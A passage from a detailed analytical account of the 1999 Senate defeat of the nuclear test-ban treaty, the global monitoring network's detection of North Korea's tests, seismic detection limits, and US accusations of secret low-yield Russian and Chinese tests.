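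Opponents warned that Iraq and North Korea would test in secret. They also said that these countries could build and deploy nuclear weapons without testing. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that a state could be sure without a test that a simple gun-type bomb would work. The United States had dropped one on Hiroshima without testing it first. This is a good argument that the treaty would not stop proliferation, but it also weakens the warning about secret tests, since a state that doesn't need tests gains less by hiding them.

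### Three weeks of politics

Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, but the Foreign Relations Committee had held no hearing devoted to it before 7 October 1999. Helms called that day's session the final hearing, and Biden said it was also the first. All 45 Democratic senators had written to Helms to demand action, and Republican leaders, who had long refused, suddenly agreed to a vote within days. Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, said in the Congressional Record (1999) that Trent Lott, the majority leader, had not wanted to schedule the vote, but that Democrats had urged and perhaps goaded him until he did so "in a context where the treaty is assured to be defeated".

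The schedule left senators little time to study the treaty. The Intelligence Committee held one two-hour hearing and wrote no report. Lehman was invited to testify two days in advance. The debate agreement allowed each party's leader to propose one amendment and barred senators from attaching the reservations and conditions they normally use to make a doubtful treaty acceptable. Levin contrasted this with the Senate's handling of the Chemical Weapons Convention. When that vote got caught up in the 1996 presidential campaign, the Senate postponed it until after the election and used the time to add conditions.

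Many senators in both parties wanted to postpone this vote as well, but Republican leaders set conditions. Helms demanded that Clinton withdraw the treaty in writing and ask the Senate not to consider it again during his presidency. According to Specter, Lott did not want Democrats to spend an election year demanding a vote. Clinton discussed the matter with senators over dinner on 5 October and declined to promise that he would not raise the treaty in 2000, saying he would have a hard time explaining such a promise to American allies. Specter suggested holding the vote a week after the 2000 election, but the Senate did not do so.

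On 8 October the leaders of Britain, France and Germany urged the Senate in the *New York Times* to ratify the treaty. On 13 October it received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 it needed. Even if every Democrat had voted for it, 22 Republicans would have had to join them.

### Why the treaty lost

Verification gave opponents a strong argument because the zero-yield decision meant that the United States could not detect every violation. Shelby called it his primary reason for opposing the treaty, and Warner put it first among his objections. But several prominent opponents would probably have voted or advised the same way even if monitoring had been perfect. Eight of the eleven paragraphs in the former secretaries' letter deal with the reliability of American weapons and its consequences, and one deals with verification. Vessey's letter, which Warner had printed in the Congressional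 Record, does not discuss detection. Vessey wanted the United States to keep developing new nuclear weapons and occasionally test them. Weinberger's objection concerned enforcement rather than detection. He told the Foreign Relations Committee that if other countries broke the treaty, the United States would pass resolutions and the violators would carry on.

Twenty years later, Péczeli and Goodwin identified five technical issues as especially significant in the debate. Three concerned American weapons and the people who look after them: confidence in existing warheads, the ability to certify new ones, and the survival of test expertise. Their selection fits the letters, and doubts about reliability probably harmed the treaty more than doubts about detection did.

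Neither kind of doubt explains why the vote divided so sharply by party. On 5 October, before Cohen, Shelton and the laboratory directors had testified in public, Warner told Republican senators at a lunch that the record justified a vote against the treaty. He later told Specter that the record would also support a vote in favour, depending on how one looked at the evidence. His rule was that any reasonable doubt should count against ratification. Distinguished experts stood on both sides, so this rule made defeat almost certain whatever the experts said.

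The comparison with 1963 suggests that politics also affected the outcome. The Joint Chiefs supported a treaty with safeguards in both years, and in 1999 four former chairmen did too, but this time they persuaded very few Republicans. This was partly because the 1963 treaty had allowed underground tests to continue, and partly because of distrust of Clinton. Kirkpatrick and Weinberger both used their testimony to accuse the administration of obstructing missile defence, and Kirkpatrick called the treaty a long step toward "unilateral nuclear disarmament". Warner discounted the uniformed witnesses, saying that they wanted to support their commander in chief. Specter had put that suspicion to General Shelton, who answered that these were his honest views and that he could always retire.

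The hurried schedule mattered most to people who were undecided. On 5 October Henry Kissinger had joined two other former officials, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch, in asking for a delay. He announced his opposition only on the day of the vote, after the attempt to postpone it had failed. Still, a few more months might not have produced 67 votes. Opponents had prepared for a long time, and the letters they quoted in 1999 were Hecker's and Tarter's replies to questions Kyl had sent two years earlier. The administration and its allies had demanded a vote without first securing the Republicans they needed.

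A treaty with a 1-kiloton limit would have faced milder opposition. Lehman told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the debate would have been less intense if the treaty had expired after a fixed time, set its limits at more verifiable levels and allowed tests when needed. A 1-kiloton limit would have partly answered both main objections, because most undetectable tests would have been legal and the laboratories could have carried out the experiments Hecker wanted.

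A 1-kiloton limit would not have ended the argument about cheating. Monitors would have had to measure yields close to 1 kiloton, with the same difficulties that had made the 150-kiloton limit so contentious, and a state could have muffled a 5-kiloton explosion so that it looked like a permitted one. Other countries probably would not have signed either. Ledogar had been unable to get them to accept a limit of even 4 pounds. States without nuclear weapons had been promised a ban on all tests, and they would have had little reason to accept a treaty that let the nuclear powers continue testing.

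## What the global monitoring network has detected since 1999

In 1999 senators were debating a monitoring network that was only partly built. Richard Garwin predicted that it would have a good chance of registering a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and the treaty's opponents warned that North Korea would test in secret. Most of the stations now exist, and North Korea has carried out six underground tests, so there is a record to compare with both forecasts.

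### Designing the network before there was a treaty

In 1976, the disarmament committee in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group's mandate did not allow it to assess whether such an exchange would be good enough to verify a test ban, so its Western, Soviet and neutral seismologists avoided the question that had divided the scientists of 1959. The group met for twenty years, including long periods when nobody was negotiating a comprehensive treaty.

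The group ran three large trials. In 1984 analysts around the world read arrival times and amplitudes off their own records and sent the numbers over weather-service circuits. In 1991 they exchanged the recorded waves themselves, so analysts at the data centres could check the readings. The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. A core set of stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington, and the centre requested records from a larger second set when it needed them to locate an event. The treaty's seismic network has the same two-part structure. The Conference of Experts had designed its network in seven weeks in 1958, with records of one underground nuclear explosion. By the time the treaty opened for signature in 1996, seismologists had been running a prototype on real earthquakes for more than a year.

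The finished International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities, made up of 16 laboratories and four kinds of station:

- 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground. Fifty of them send data continuously, and the other 120 send it on request.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure xenon gas.

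The network relies mainly on seismic stations to detect underground tests, but only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. When one of them detects radioactive material, meteorologists use wind records to work out where the air came from.

All the data go to a centre in Vienna run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which operates provisionally until the treaty enters into force. The centre screens the data and, as the National Academy of Sciences explains, makes both raw and processed records available to every member state. Governments then judge for themselves what happened.

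### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea carried out a nuclear test on 9 October 2006, six days after announcing it. According to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, only about 60 percent of the network was running. Even so, 22 of its stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of xenon-133. This gas loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so only around a sixth was left by then.

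The second test, on 25 May 2009, was larger. Sixty-one stations recorded it, but none found radioactive gas. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea had contained more than 99.9 percent of the radioactivity. It lists better technique and good luck among the possible reasons, and also mentions the possibility that North Korea faked the test with conventional explosives. Based on the published yields, a fake would have taken at least a thousand tons of explosive, which makes it unlikely, but seismology alone could not exclude it.

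The missing gas was awkward for the treaty's supporters. Hafemeister had argued in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: Effectively Verifiable* in 2008 that a secret tester would very probably release more than 0.1 percent of the radioactive products, enough for the network to detect. He thought this risk was especially serious for inexperienced testers, but the next test was by an inexperienced tester and apparently released less than 0.1 percent.

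The third test took place on 12 February 2013. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) reports that 94 seismic and two infrasound stations recorded it, and member states received data before North Korea announced the test. Analysts located it to within an area of 181 square kilometres, compared with 265 for the 2009 test and 880 for the 2006 test. A month later they still had no radioactive gas to report. On 23 April, ten weeks after the test, the organisation announced that two stations had found xenon consistent with the explosion. It later named the stations as Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia.

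North Korea conducted two nuclear tests in 2016. E-International Relations counts 27 seismic stations for the January test, probably those that contributed to the first automatic detection. CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) reports that 25 stations contributed to the first automatic detection of the September test and more than 100 to the later analysis. Member states received a briefing within about eight hours.

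North Korea's sixth and largest test took place on 3 September 2017. Analysts first put its magnitude at 5.8 and then raised it to 6.1, which roughly doubles the estimated yield. More than 100 stations contributed data. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* described the event only as consistent with a man-made explosion, because nobody could class it as nuclear without radioactive evidence. A conference abstract, *IMS radionuclide monitoring after the announced nuclear test of the DPRK* (2017), reports that stations measured raised levels of xenon afterwards but does not attribute the gas to the test.

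The table gives the magnitudes measured by the treaty's network and two sets of yields, both taken or calculated from *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019). The range covers earlier published estimates. The single figure comes from the formula the paper fitted to the site, *m* = 4.13 + 0.9 log *Y*. That formula uses American magnitudes, which run 0.2 units higher than the network's.

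| Test | Network magnitude | Published yields (kilotons) | Yield by the site formula (kilotons) | Network stations | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1.5 | 22 | Found after two weeks |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1 to 10.5 | 4 | 61 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 7.5 to 32.5 | 12 | 96 | Reported after ten weeks |
| January 2016 | 4.9 | 2 to 24.4 | 12 | At least 27 | None reported |
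| September 2016 | 5.1 | 3 to 115 | 20 | More than 100 | None reported |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 30 to 300 | 260 | More than 100 | Raised levels, source not stated |

The yields of North Korea's tests are uncertain for the same reasons that Soviet yields were in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. North Korea has never supplied a yield, and nobody outside the country knows exactly what rock surrounds the tunnels or how deep they are. A deeply buried explosion can produce the same signal as a smaller one nearer the surface. *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*, a 2019 news release from the American Geophysical Union, gives a range of 148 to 328 kilotons for the 2017 test and mentions a reported American intelligence estimate of 140. If a 150-kiloton limit had applied to North Korea, governments could have argued about this test much as they argued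 about the Soviet ones. Seismologists are much more certain about how the six tests compare with one another. Steven Gibbons of NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, said that if North Korea disclosed the yield of one test, he and his colleagues could calculate the others accurately.

The detection record supports Garwin. The network was little more than half built when it recorded an explosion of roughly a kiloton at a site where it had never recorded one before. Hafemeister adds that, judging by chemical explosions in the region, seismologists would have detected an explosion as small as 2 tons there. The other seven countries he lists all had first tests of at least 9 kilotons, so seismologists would almost certainly notice if a new country tested a similar device underground in the ordinary way.

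However, North Korea did not try to hide its six tests. It announced them and conducted them in one small area with very few natural earthquakes, and there is no sign that it used a cavity to muffle them. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the 1999 dispute over evasion. Opponents who expected North Korea to test in secret were wrong about its intentions, which they could not have learned from seismology. A list of detected tests also cannot show how many the network missed, so estimates of that number depend on the network's calculated detection limits.

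### From 1 kiloton to 90 tons

The negotiators designed the network to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere with high confidence. Later estimates of the smallest explosion it can detect are lower, though they don't all describe the same thing.

After the Senate vote, Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the treaty. In *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2001), he predicted how well the main seismic stations would perform once complete. The Academies made estimates in 2002 and 2012, and the CTBTO has recently published one.

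| Source | Yield | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design goal | 1,000 tons | Anywhere |
| Shalikashvili, 2001 | Below 500 tons | All continents |
| Shalikashvili, 2001 | Below 200 tons | Historic test sites in the northern hemisphere |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 100 tons | Hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 90 tons | Parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa that transmit waves well |
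| CTBTO, 2026 | About 500 tons | Worldwide |

The 2012 figure, at 90 percent confidence, is about an eleventh of the design goal, but most of that gap comes from geography. The worldwide figure has only halved, from 1,000 tons to about 500, close to what Shalikashvili predicted. On 6 February 2026 CTBTO (2026) said that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, but eleven days later CTBTO (2026) said that it could identify events consistent with such explosions. Identification needs a clearer signal than detection, so if the second wording is the accurate one, the network can detect somewhat smaller explosions.

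The chance of detection also falls gradually below a threshold. Corden, who reviewed the 2012 report the following year, notes that it calculated the yields at which three stations would have a 90 percent and a 10 percent chance of detecting an explosion. A cheater cares about the 10 percent yield. Under Hafemeister's earlier rule, the magnitude that a network detects half the time is about half a unit below the one it detects 90 percent of the time. If the chance falls equally fast below that, the 10 percent level is a full unit down, which means roughly a tenth of the yield, or about 9 tons in the best-covered regions. A cavity that muffled the signal 70-fold would raise this to about 600 tons, which fits the report's conclusion that even a cheater with a cavity would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection to 10 percent.

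### Matching a signal with earlier tests

At known test sites seismologists can go much lower. Waves from two explosions in the same place travel through the same rock to the same station, so the two records have nearly the same shape even if one is hundreds of times smaller. A computer takes the record of an earlier test as a template, slides it along the incoming data, and calculates at each moment how closely the two agree:

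*c* = Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub> / √(Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>² · Σ *t*<sub>i</sub>²)

Here *t*<sub>i</sub> are the values in the template and *x*<sub>i</sub> the new data. A perfect match gives 1, and pure noise gives a value near zero, typically about 1/√*N* for a template with *N* independent values. Suppose *N* is 400 and the new signal is half as strong as the noise, too weak for an analyst to see. The noise alone would give about 0.05, while the signal and noise together would give about 0.45.

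Péczeli and Goodwin report that comparing new records with earlier ones from the same test site lets the network detect explosions there as small as a few tons. That is about a hundredth of the worldwide detection limit. The comparison also improves location estimates, by a factor of 10 to 100 according to Hafemeister.

Signal matching needs an earlier explosion nearby for comparison. If a state tests at a new site, analysts have no template, and a change of depth or rock makes the match worse. A good match also does not prove that the new explosion was nuclear. The method therefore makes cheating at Punggye-ri, North Korea's test site, much riskier, but it does little to help detect a first test elsewhere.

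### What the network still lacks

By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, or 91 percent. Progress has been slower than supporters expected. In 2008 Hafemeister thought it reasonable to expect 95 percent completion in about five years. In 2020 Péczeli and Goodwin found that stations were missing, particularly in the Middle East. Iran had installed its stations but turned them off, and China's had started sending data only a few years earlier.

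Still, states built most of the network without the treaty in force. Albright told the Senate in 1999 that ratification would give the United States more than 300 monitoring stations. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it now receives data from about that many facilities. According to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear Monitoring System* (2017), the network worked far better than its designers had anticipated.

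The xenon stations have become more sensitive, but background xenon is a growing problem. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release the same forms of xenon as a nuclear explosion, especially in the northern hemisphere. When xenon from several sources mixes, analysts struggle to tell how much of a sample came from a suspected test. Testers have also become better at keeping gas underground. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that xenon is becoming less useful for detecting low-yield tests. North Korea's six tests give their conclusion some support, because the network clearly linked xenon to only two of them.

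The CTBTO's public statements have not always mentioned these limits. In October 2025 its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO 2025). Four months later, journalists asked about two seismic events in China in 2020 that were too small for network data to show their cause, and he gave the 500-ton limit. In April 2026 he said that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tons, Rudaw reported. The later statements are correct, and the first would have misled a senator who relied on it.

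### Practising an inspection

Inspectors could settle some doubtful cases, but no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, and nine of the 44 required states have not yet ratified it. The treaty allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, twice what the United States proposed in 1963. The network located the 2006 test only roughly, but the area it identified would have fitted within that limit. The inspected state may close off sites of up to 4 square kilometres each, totalling no more than 50 square kilometres, though Shalikashvili points out that it must let some inspectors in if measurements from outside prove insufficient.

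The CTBTO has held large rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014, and in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the Namibian exercise involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, with a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. Floyd told Kommersant, in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), that one group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that had asked for the inspection. Russian experts took part, and the organisers used no nuclear material.

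A field exercise is a real advance on 1963, when Vela's scientists had to tell Congress that they had never tried an inspection in the field. But it mainly tests procedures and equipment. The organisers know that there is something to find, and a state that had contained its test well might leave much less to find.

### Five verdicts

Shalikashvili recommended ratification. He thought that even an experienced tester was unlikely to hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, and that smaller tests would not let Russia or any other advanced nuclear power undermine the American deterrent. To reassure doubtful senators, he proposed that the government and the Senate review the treaty together every ten years.

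In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences study he had requested reached the same limit for hidden tests. Its panel was not asked whether the United States should ratify, but by Hafemeister's account it found that the worst case without a treaty threatened American security far more than the worst case of secret testing under one. The 2012 committee concluded that the United States could deal with secret tests as effectively under the treaty as without it. Corden read this as removing the technical objections to ratification, although the committee itself did not recommend ratifying.

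Péczeli and Goodwin were more cautious in 2020, writing that "significant questions remain" about the network's efficacy and reliability. They thought it could probably detect militarily significant tests at known sites but might miss some at secret ones, particularly if Russia or China tried to evade it. They accepted the 2012 committee's detection figures. Their conclusions differed mainly because they asked whether the network would reveal violations, while the committee also asked whether undetected violations would harm the United States. They added that nobody can yet say how far the network deters cheating, and that outsiders cannot judge how much American intelligence makes up for the network's gaps.

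The improvements did not persuade some critics. In *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Spring (2011) argued that a zero-yield ban had been impossible to verify in 1999 and remained so. He was right that the network would miss extremely small tests, and a senior official in the Obama administration had conceded as much, though she called such a test far-fetched. By his standard, lowering the detection threshold from 1 kiloton to 90 tons made no difference, because 90 tons is still far above zero. Corden observed that critics had come to treat smaller and smaller explosions as a threat over the decades. In 1960, American negotiators would have accepted a treaty that left all tests below about 20 kilotons unpoliced.

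## Accusations of secret tests at very low yield

The comprehensive treaty bans even explosions tens of thousands of times smaller than 90 tons, the smallest yield that the monitoring network can detect in its best-covered regions. No distant instrument could verify the ban at such low yields, so the sceptics' case is strongest for these tests. American officials have accused first Russia and then China of secretly testing at these yields. One early suspicion turned out to be wrong, and public evidence has neither confirmed nor disproved the others.

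### Why a hydronuclear test leaves so little trace

In a hydronuclear test, chemical explosives squeeze a core that designers have altered so that it cannot work as a bomb. A chain reaction starts, but the core flies apart before the reaction releases much energy. In a subcritical experiment, which the treaty allows, the explosives squeeze plutonium in the same way, but no self-sustaining reaction begins. Both can take place in the same kind of sealed underground chamber, with the same vehicles and cables visible to satellites outside.

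A test might use 200 pounds of chemical explosive and have a nuclear yield of 4 pounds, the limit that American negotiators once wanted. Even if technicians packed the device tightly into hard rock, the explosion would have a magnitude of only about 0.4 by the National Research Council's formula for small explosions. A network that detects events down to magnitude 3.25 would need to be about 700 times as sensitive to detect it. Even then, seismology could not distinguish it from a chemical explosion, as Garwin told the Senate in 1999.

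Radioactive gas is little more help, because the amount produced is proportional to the yield. North Korea's 2009 test, of about 4 kilotons, apparently went undetected by the network's gas detectors because it released less than 0.1 percent of its radioactive products. That 0.1 percent equals the entire output of a 4-ton explosion. A 4-pound test produces about 2,000 times less, so it could leak everything and probably still go unnoticed abroad.

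However, radiation detectors beside the chamber would almost certainly pick up the neutrons from even one pound of nuclear yield. That yield takes roughly 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> fissions, and each fission releases two or three neutrons.

### What counts as zero

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but defines neither term. The five nuclear powers' confidential agreement to draw the line at criticality is not part of the treaty's text. The CTBTO's Group of Eminent Persons maintained in a statement (CTBTO, 2019) that all signatories read the treaty as a zero-yield ban.

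A government that wanted a looser reading could cite an American precedent. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 hydronuclear experiments, none with a nuclear yield above half a pound. The Eisenhower administration decided that these were not weapon tests, and the laboratory disclosed them only in 1987. A Russian or Chinese official might likewise reason that an experiment is not a "nuclear explosion" if it releases far less energy from nuclear reactions than from its chemical explosive.

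The treaty's legal status leaves more room for argument. Because the treaty is not in force, each nuclear power observes a moratorium it declared for itself. As signatories, they are still bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, the five powers declared in September 2016 that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that purpose. But their declaration used the same undefined term. A state found to have carried out a hydronuclear test may have cheated knowingly, or it may have thought the test was legal.

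### The event under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya. American officials knew of activity at the Russian test site there, and some suspected a nuclear explosion. The *Washington Times* reported the suspicion later that month, a few weeks before Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate.

Seismologists used the arrival times of the seismic waves to place the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They also found a much smaller event that occurred in nearly the same place about four hours later, a pattern typical of an earthquake and its aftershock. After consulting outside experts, the CIA publicly concluded in November that the event was not nuclear and had no connection with the test site.

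Supporters of the treaty could say that open seismic data had corrected a false alarm within weeks. Opponents could reply that the government had taken over two months to withdraw its suspicion about an event that many stations had recorded. A tightly packed explosion of magnitude 3.3 would have had a yield of about 70 tons, far above the hydronuclear range. The more accurate location therefore cleared Russia of that one explosion but provided no evidence about what Russia had been doing in its tunnels.

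### Accusations without a public signal

American intelligence analysts disagreed for years over whether Russia was secretly carrying out very small nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya or only the subcritical experiments that the treaty allows. The *New York Times* reported the dispute in March 2001. Both sides were looking at much the same activity. In 2009 opponents of the treaty on a congressional commission wrote that Russia was apparently conducting low-yield tests and that China possibly was too.

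The US government made the accusation official ten years later. On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in a speech that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. When the audience pressed him, he said only that Russia was able to carry out tests with a nuclear yield. On 13 June his agency went further and said that Russia had conducted such tests. It gave no date, place or size for them. Russia denied the accusation.

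The agency gave outsiders no details they could check, not even a date, so seismologists could not search their records for a signal. The agency also did not explain in its statement whether Russia accepted the American definition of a test. It may have had good evidence from agents or intercepted messages, which would make the secrecy understandable.

### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

The accusation against China is much more specific. The United States had already voiced suspicions about activity at Lop Nur, the desert site of China's past tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) recounts that the State Department wrote in an August 2019 compliance report that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The department did not accuse China of a violation.

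On 6 February 2026 in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of using decoupling to hide them. He also mentioned yields in the hundreds of tons, but in the words that NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) quotes, he was describing tests he said China was preparing, not the one in June 2020. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a time of 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and a magnitude of 2.75 for the alleged June 2020 test.

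The CTBTO's two replies are compatible, although they look contradictory. It first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. After Yeaw specified the minute of the alleged test, the CTBTO reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said its data alone could not establish their cause. Its published coordinates put the events about 60 kilometres apart and roughly 100 kilometres from where China tested in the 1990s. Locations estimated from signals this weak can be badly wrong, so the 100-kilometre distance is not strong evidence against the accusation.

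A station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal. According to RCTWG (2026), a Californian earthquake and tsunami group, the station is more than 450 miles from Lop Nur, and the ten Chinese tests recorded from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest of those tests produced waves about 140 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

NORSAR in Norway independently found the 9:18 signal. Liang reports that its seismologists saw compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. They added that earthquakes sometimes produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. They said they could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

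In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) used template matching to search the network's data for 21 to 23 June, with 76 earlier events as templates. The search covered a large area around Lop Nur and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Kitov did not single out any as a possible test.

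This search has several weaknesses as evidence. Kitov took only the date from news reports and was unsure which time zone it referred to, and analysts had not reviewed the 30 events. The templates came from a catalogue that began in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so the search did not fairly test what matching can reveal at a known test site.

China called the accusation "completely groundless". Its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the accusation, but that it fitted earlier speculation by outside experts.

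### How large the explosion would have been

If the event was an explosion, its estimated yield depends almost entirely on how well a cavity muffled it. By the National Research Council's formula, *m* = 4.45 + log *Y*, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons if the explosion was tamped. The table shows that figure multiplied by various decoupling factors.

| Conditions | Decoupling factor | Yield |
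|---|---|---|
| Tamped in hard rock | None | 20 tons |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity (Kitov) | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tons |
| Chemical explosions in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 400 to 800 tons |
| Best result in salt | 70 | 1,400 tons |

China tested at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, so the last row is unlikely to apply. The chemical explosion the United States set off in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026 may help narrow the rest of the range.

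The published American figures are hard to reconcile. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in September 2026 officials told the *Wall Street Journal* the accusation concerned a 10-ton explosion. By the same formula, a tamped explosion of 10 tons has a magnitude of 2.45, below Yeaw's 2.75. If a cavity had muffled it even fivefold, the magnitude would have been about 1.75. Either there was little or no decoupling, or 10 tons is the apparent yield and the true yield was much larger. Different rock or an error of a few tenths in the magnitude could explain a gap of 0.3 but not a gap of 1.0.

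The public evidence therefore shows that something shook the ground at 9:18 and gives some reason to think it was an explosion, but no reason to think it was a nuclear explosion rather than a chemical one. A nuclear test would have left xenon-133 in the air for a few weeks at most, and nearly six years had passed by the time DiNanno spoke. Rodgers and Bermudez studied satellite pictures of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, but such pictures can only show drilling and new tunnels, not whether a chain reaction took place inside one. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the government had further intelligence (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, told NPR that he took the accusation seriously partly because the government might have such intelligence.

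### Unverifiable or unimportant

In October 2026 Yeaw argued at the United Nations that the treaty's monitoring is unfit for checking a strict zero-yield ban, the same conclusion opponents drew in 1999. He also repeated the accusations against both Russia and China. He accepted that the five nuclear powers had agreed on the zero-yield standard, so he was objecting to its enforcement. The American mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

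He is right about the instruments, and Robert Floyd, the head of the monitoring organisation, largely agrees. Floyd told the UN General Assembly that "500 tons is not zero tons" and called for steps to build confidence below that level (CTBTO, 2026).

The accusation against China doesn't clearly support this view, though. If China muffled a very small test and American analysts identified it through national monitoring, they caught the kind of violation that is supposed to be undetectable. If they can't be sure that they identified one, the case for a violation is weak. Yeaw could answer that analysts may catch one test and miss several others, and that an accusation made more than five years late would not meet Nitze's requirement of detection in time to act. Both answers are sound, but the second depends on when the government reached its conclusion, which it has not disclosed.

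Defenders of the treaty answer that tests this small matter little, which is convincing for hydronuclear tests but less so for larger yields. The National Research Council thought hydronuclear tests useful mainly for checking safety, resolving some problems in computer codes and validating some simple fission designs. Liang cites the Council's finding that a state could use tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton to pursue improved implosion designs and prove compact weapons. Zhao suggested that China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war, or new warheads for hypersonic missiles. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, against more than 1,000 American ones, so its designers may have more to learn from a small explosion than American designers do.

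Whether the alleged test mattered depends on its yield, as the table shows. A 10-ton test would have been modestly useful, while an 800-ton test could have advanced a new design. The public data are consistent with either yield.

### Opening the test sites

Proposals to settle such disputes through access to test sites predate the accusation against China. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, recalls that in 2005 his group and others suggested confidence-building measures at the test sites, which some states dismissed as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments and confirm that no self-sustaining reaction had occurred. Nobody has put the plan into practice.

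On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five powers on confidence-building measures, including ways to detect tests "of any yield". On 6 October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays CNN's account that China first raised the idea and that the officials discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Three days later senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. The association called the prospects for the five-power talks "murky" after a presentation by Yeaw that week, which several diplomatic observers described as "confrontational".

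Hruby's method is physically sound, since detectors a few metres away can easily pick up neutrons that nobody could detect from abroad. But visitors would see only the experiments their hosts invited them to. A state could carry out a permitted experiment in front of them and a forbidden one in another tunnel, unless the visitors could also leave instruments behind or choose where to look. Hosts would worry that the detectors might reveal details of warhead design, as American officials did when they negotiated the treaty's inspection rules.

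Access now would be less useful for the 2020 case. If there had been a nuclear explosion, long-lived fission products would still be in the chamber, but inspectors would have to find the right chamber, and China would have to let them take samples. If they found nothing, the accusers could say the inspectors had looked in the wrong place. An on-site inspection under the treaty soon after the signal would have been more useful, because inspectors could have searched for short-lived gases, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force.

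### The moratorium

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Some officials already wanted to end this moratorium before the accusation against China became public. Members of the first Trump administration debated in 2020 whether to resume tests to gain leverage in negotiations with Russia and China, according to the arms control project Deep Cuts (2026). Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023.

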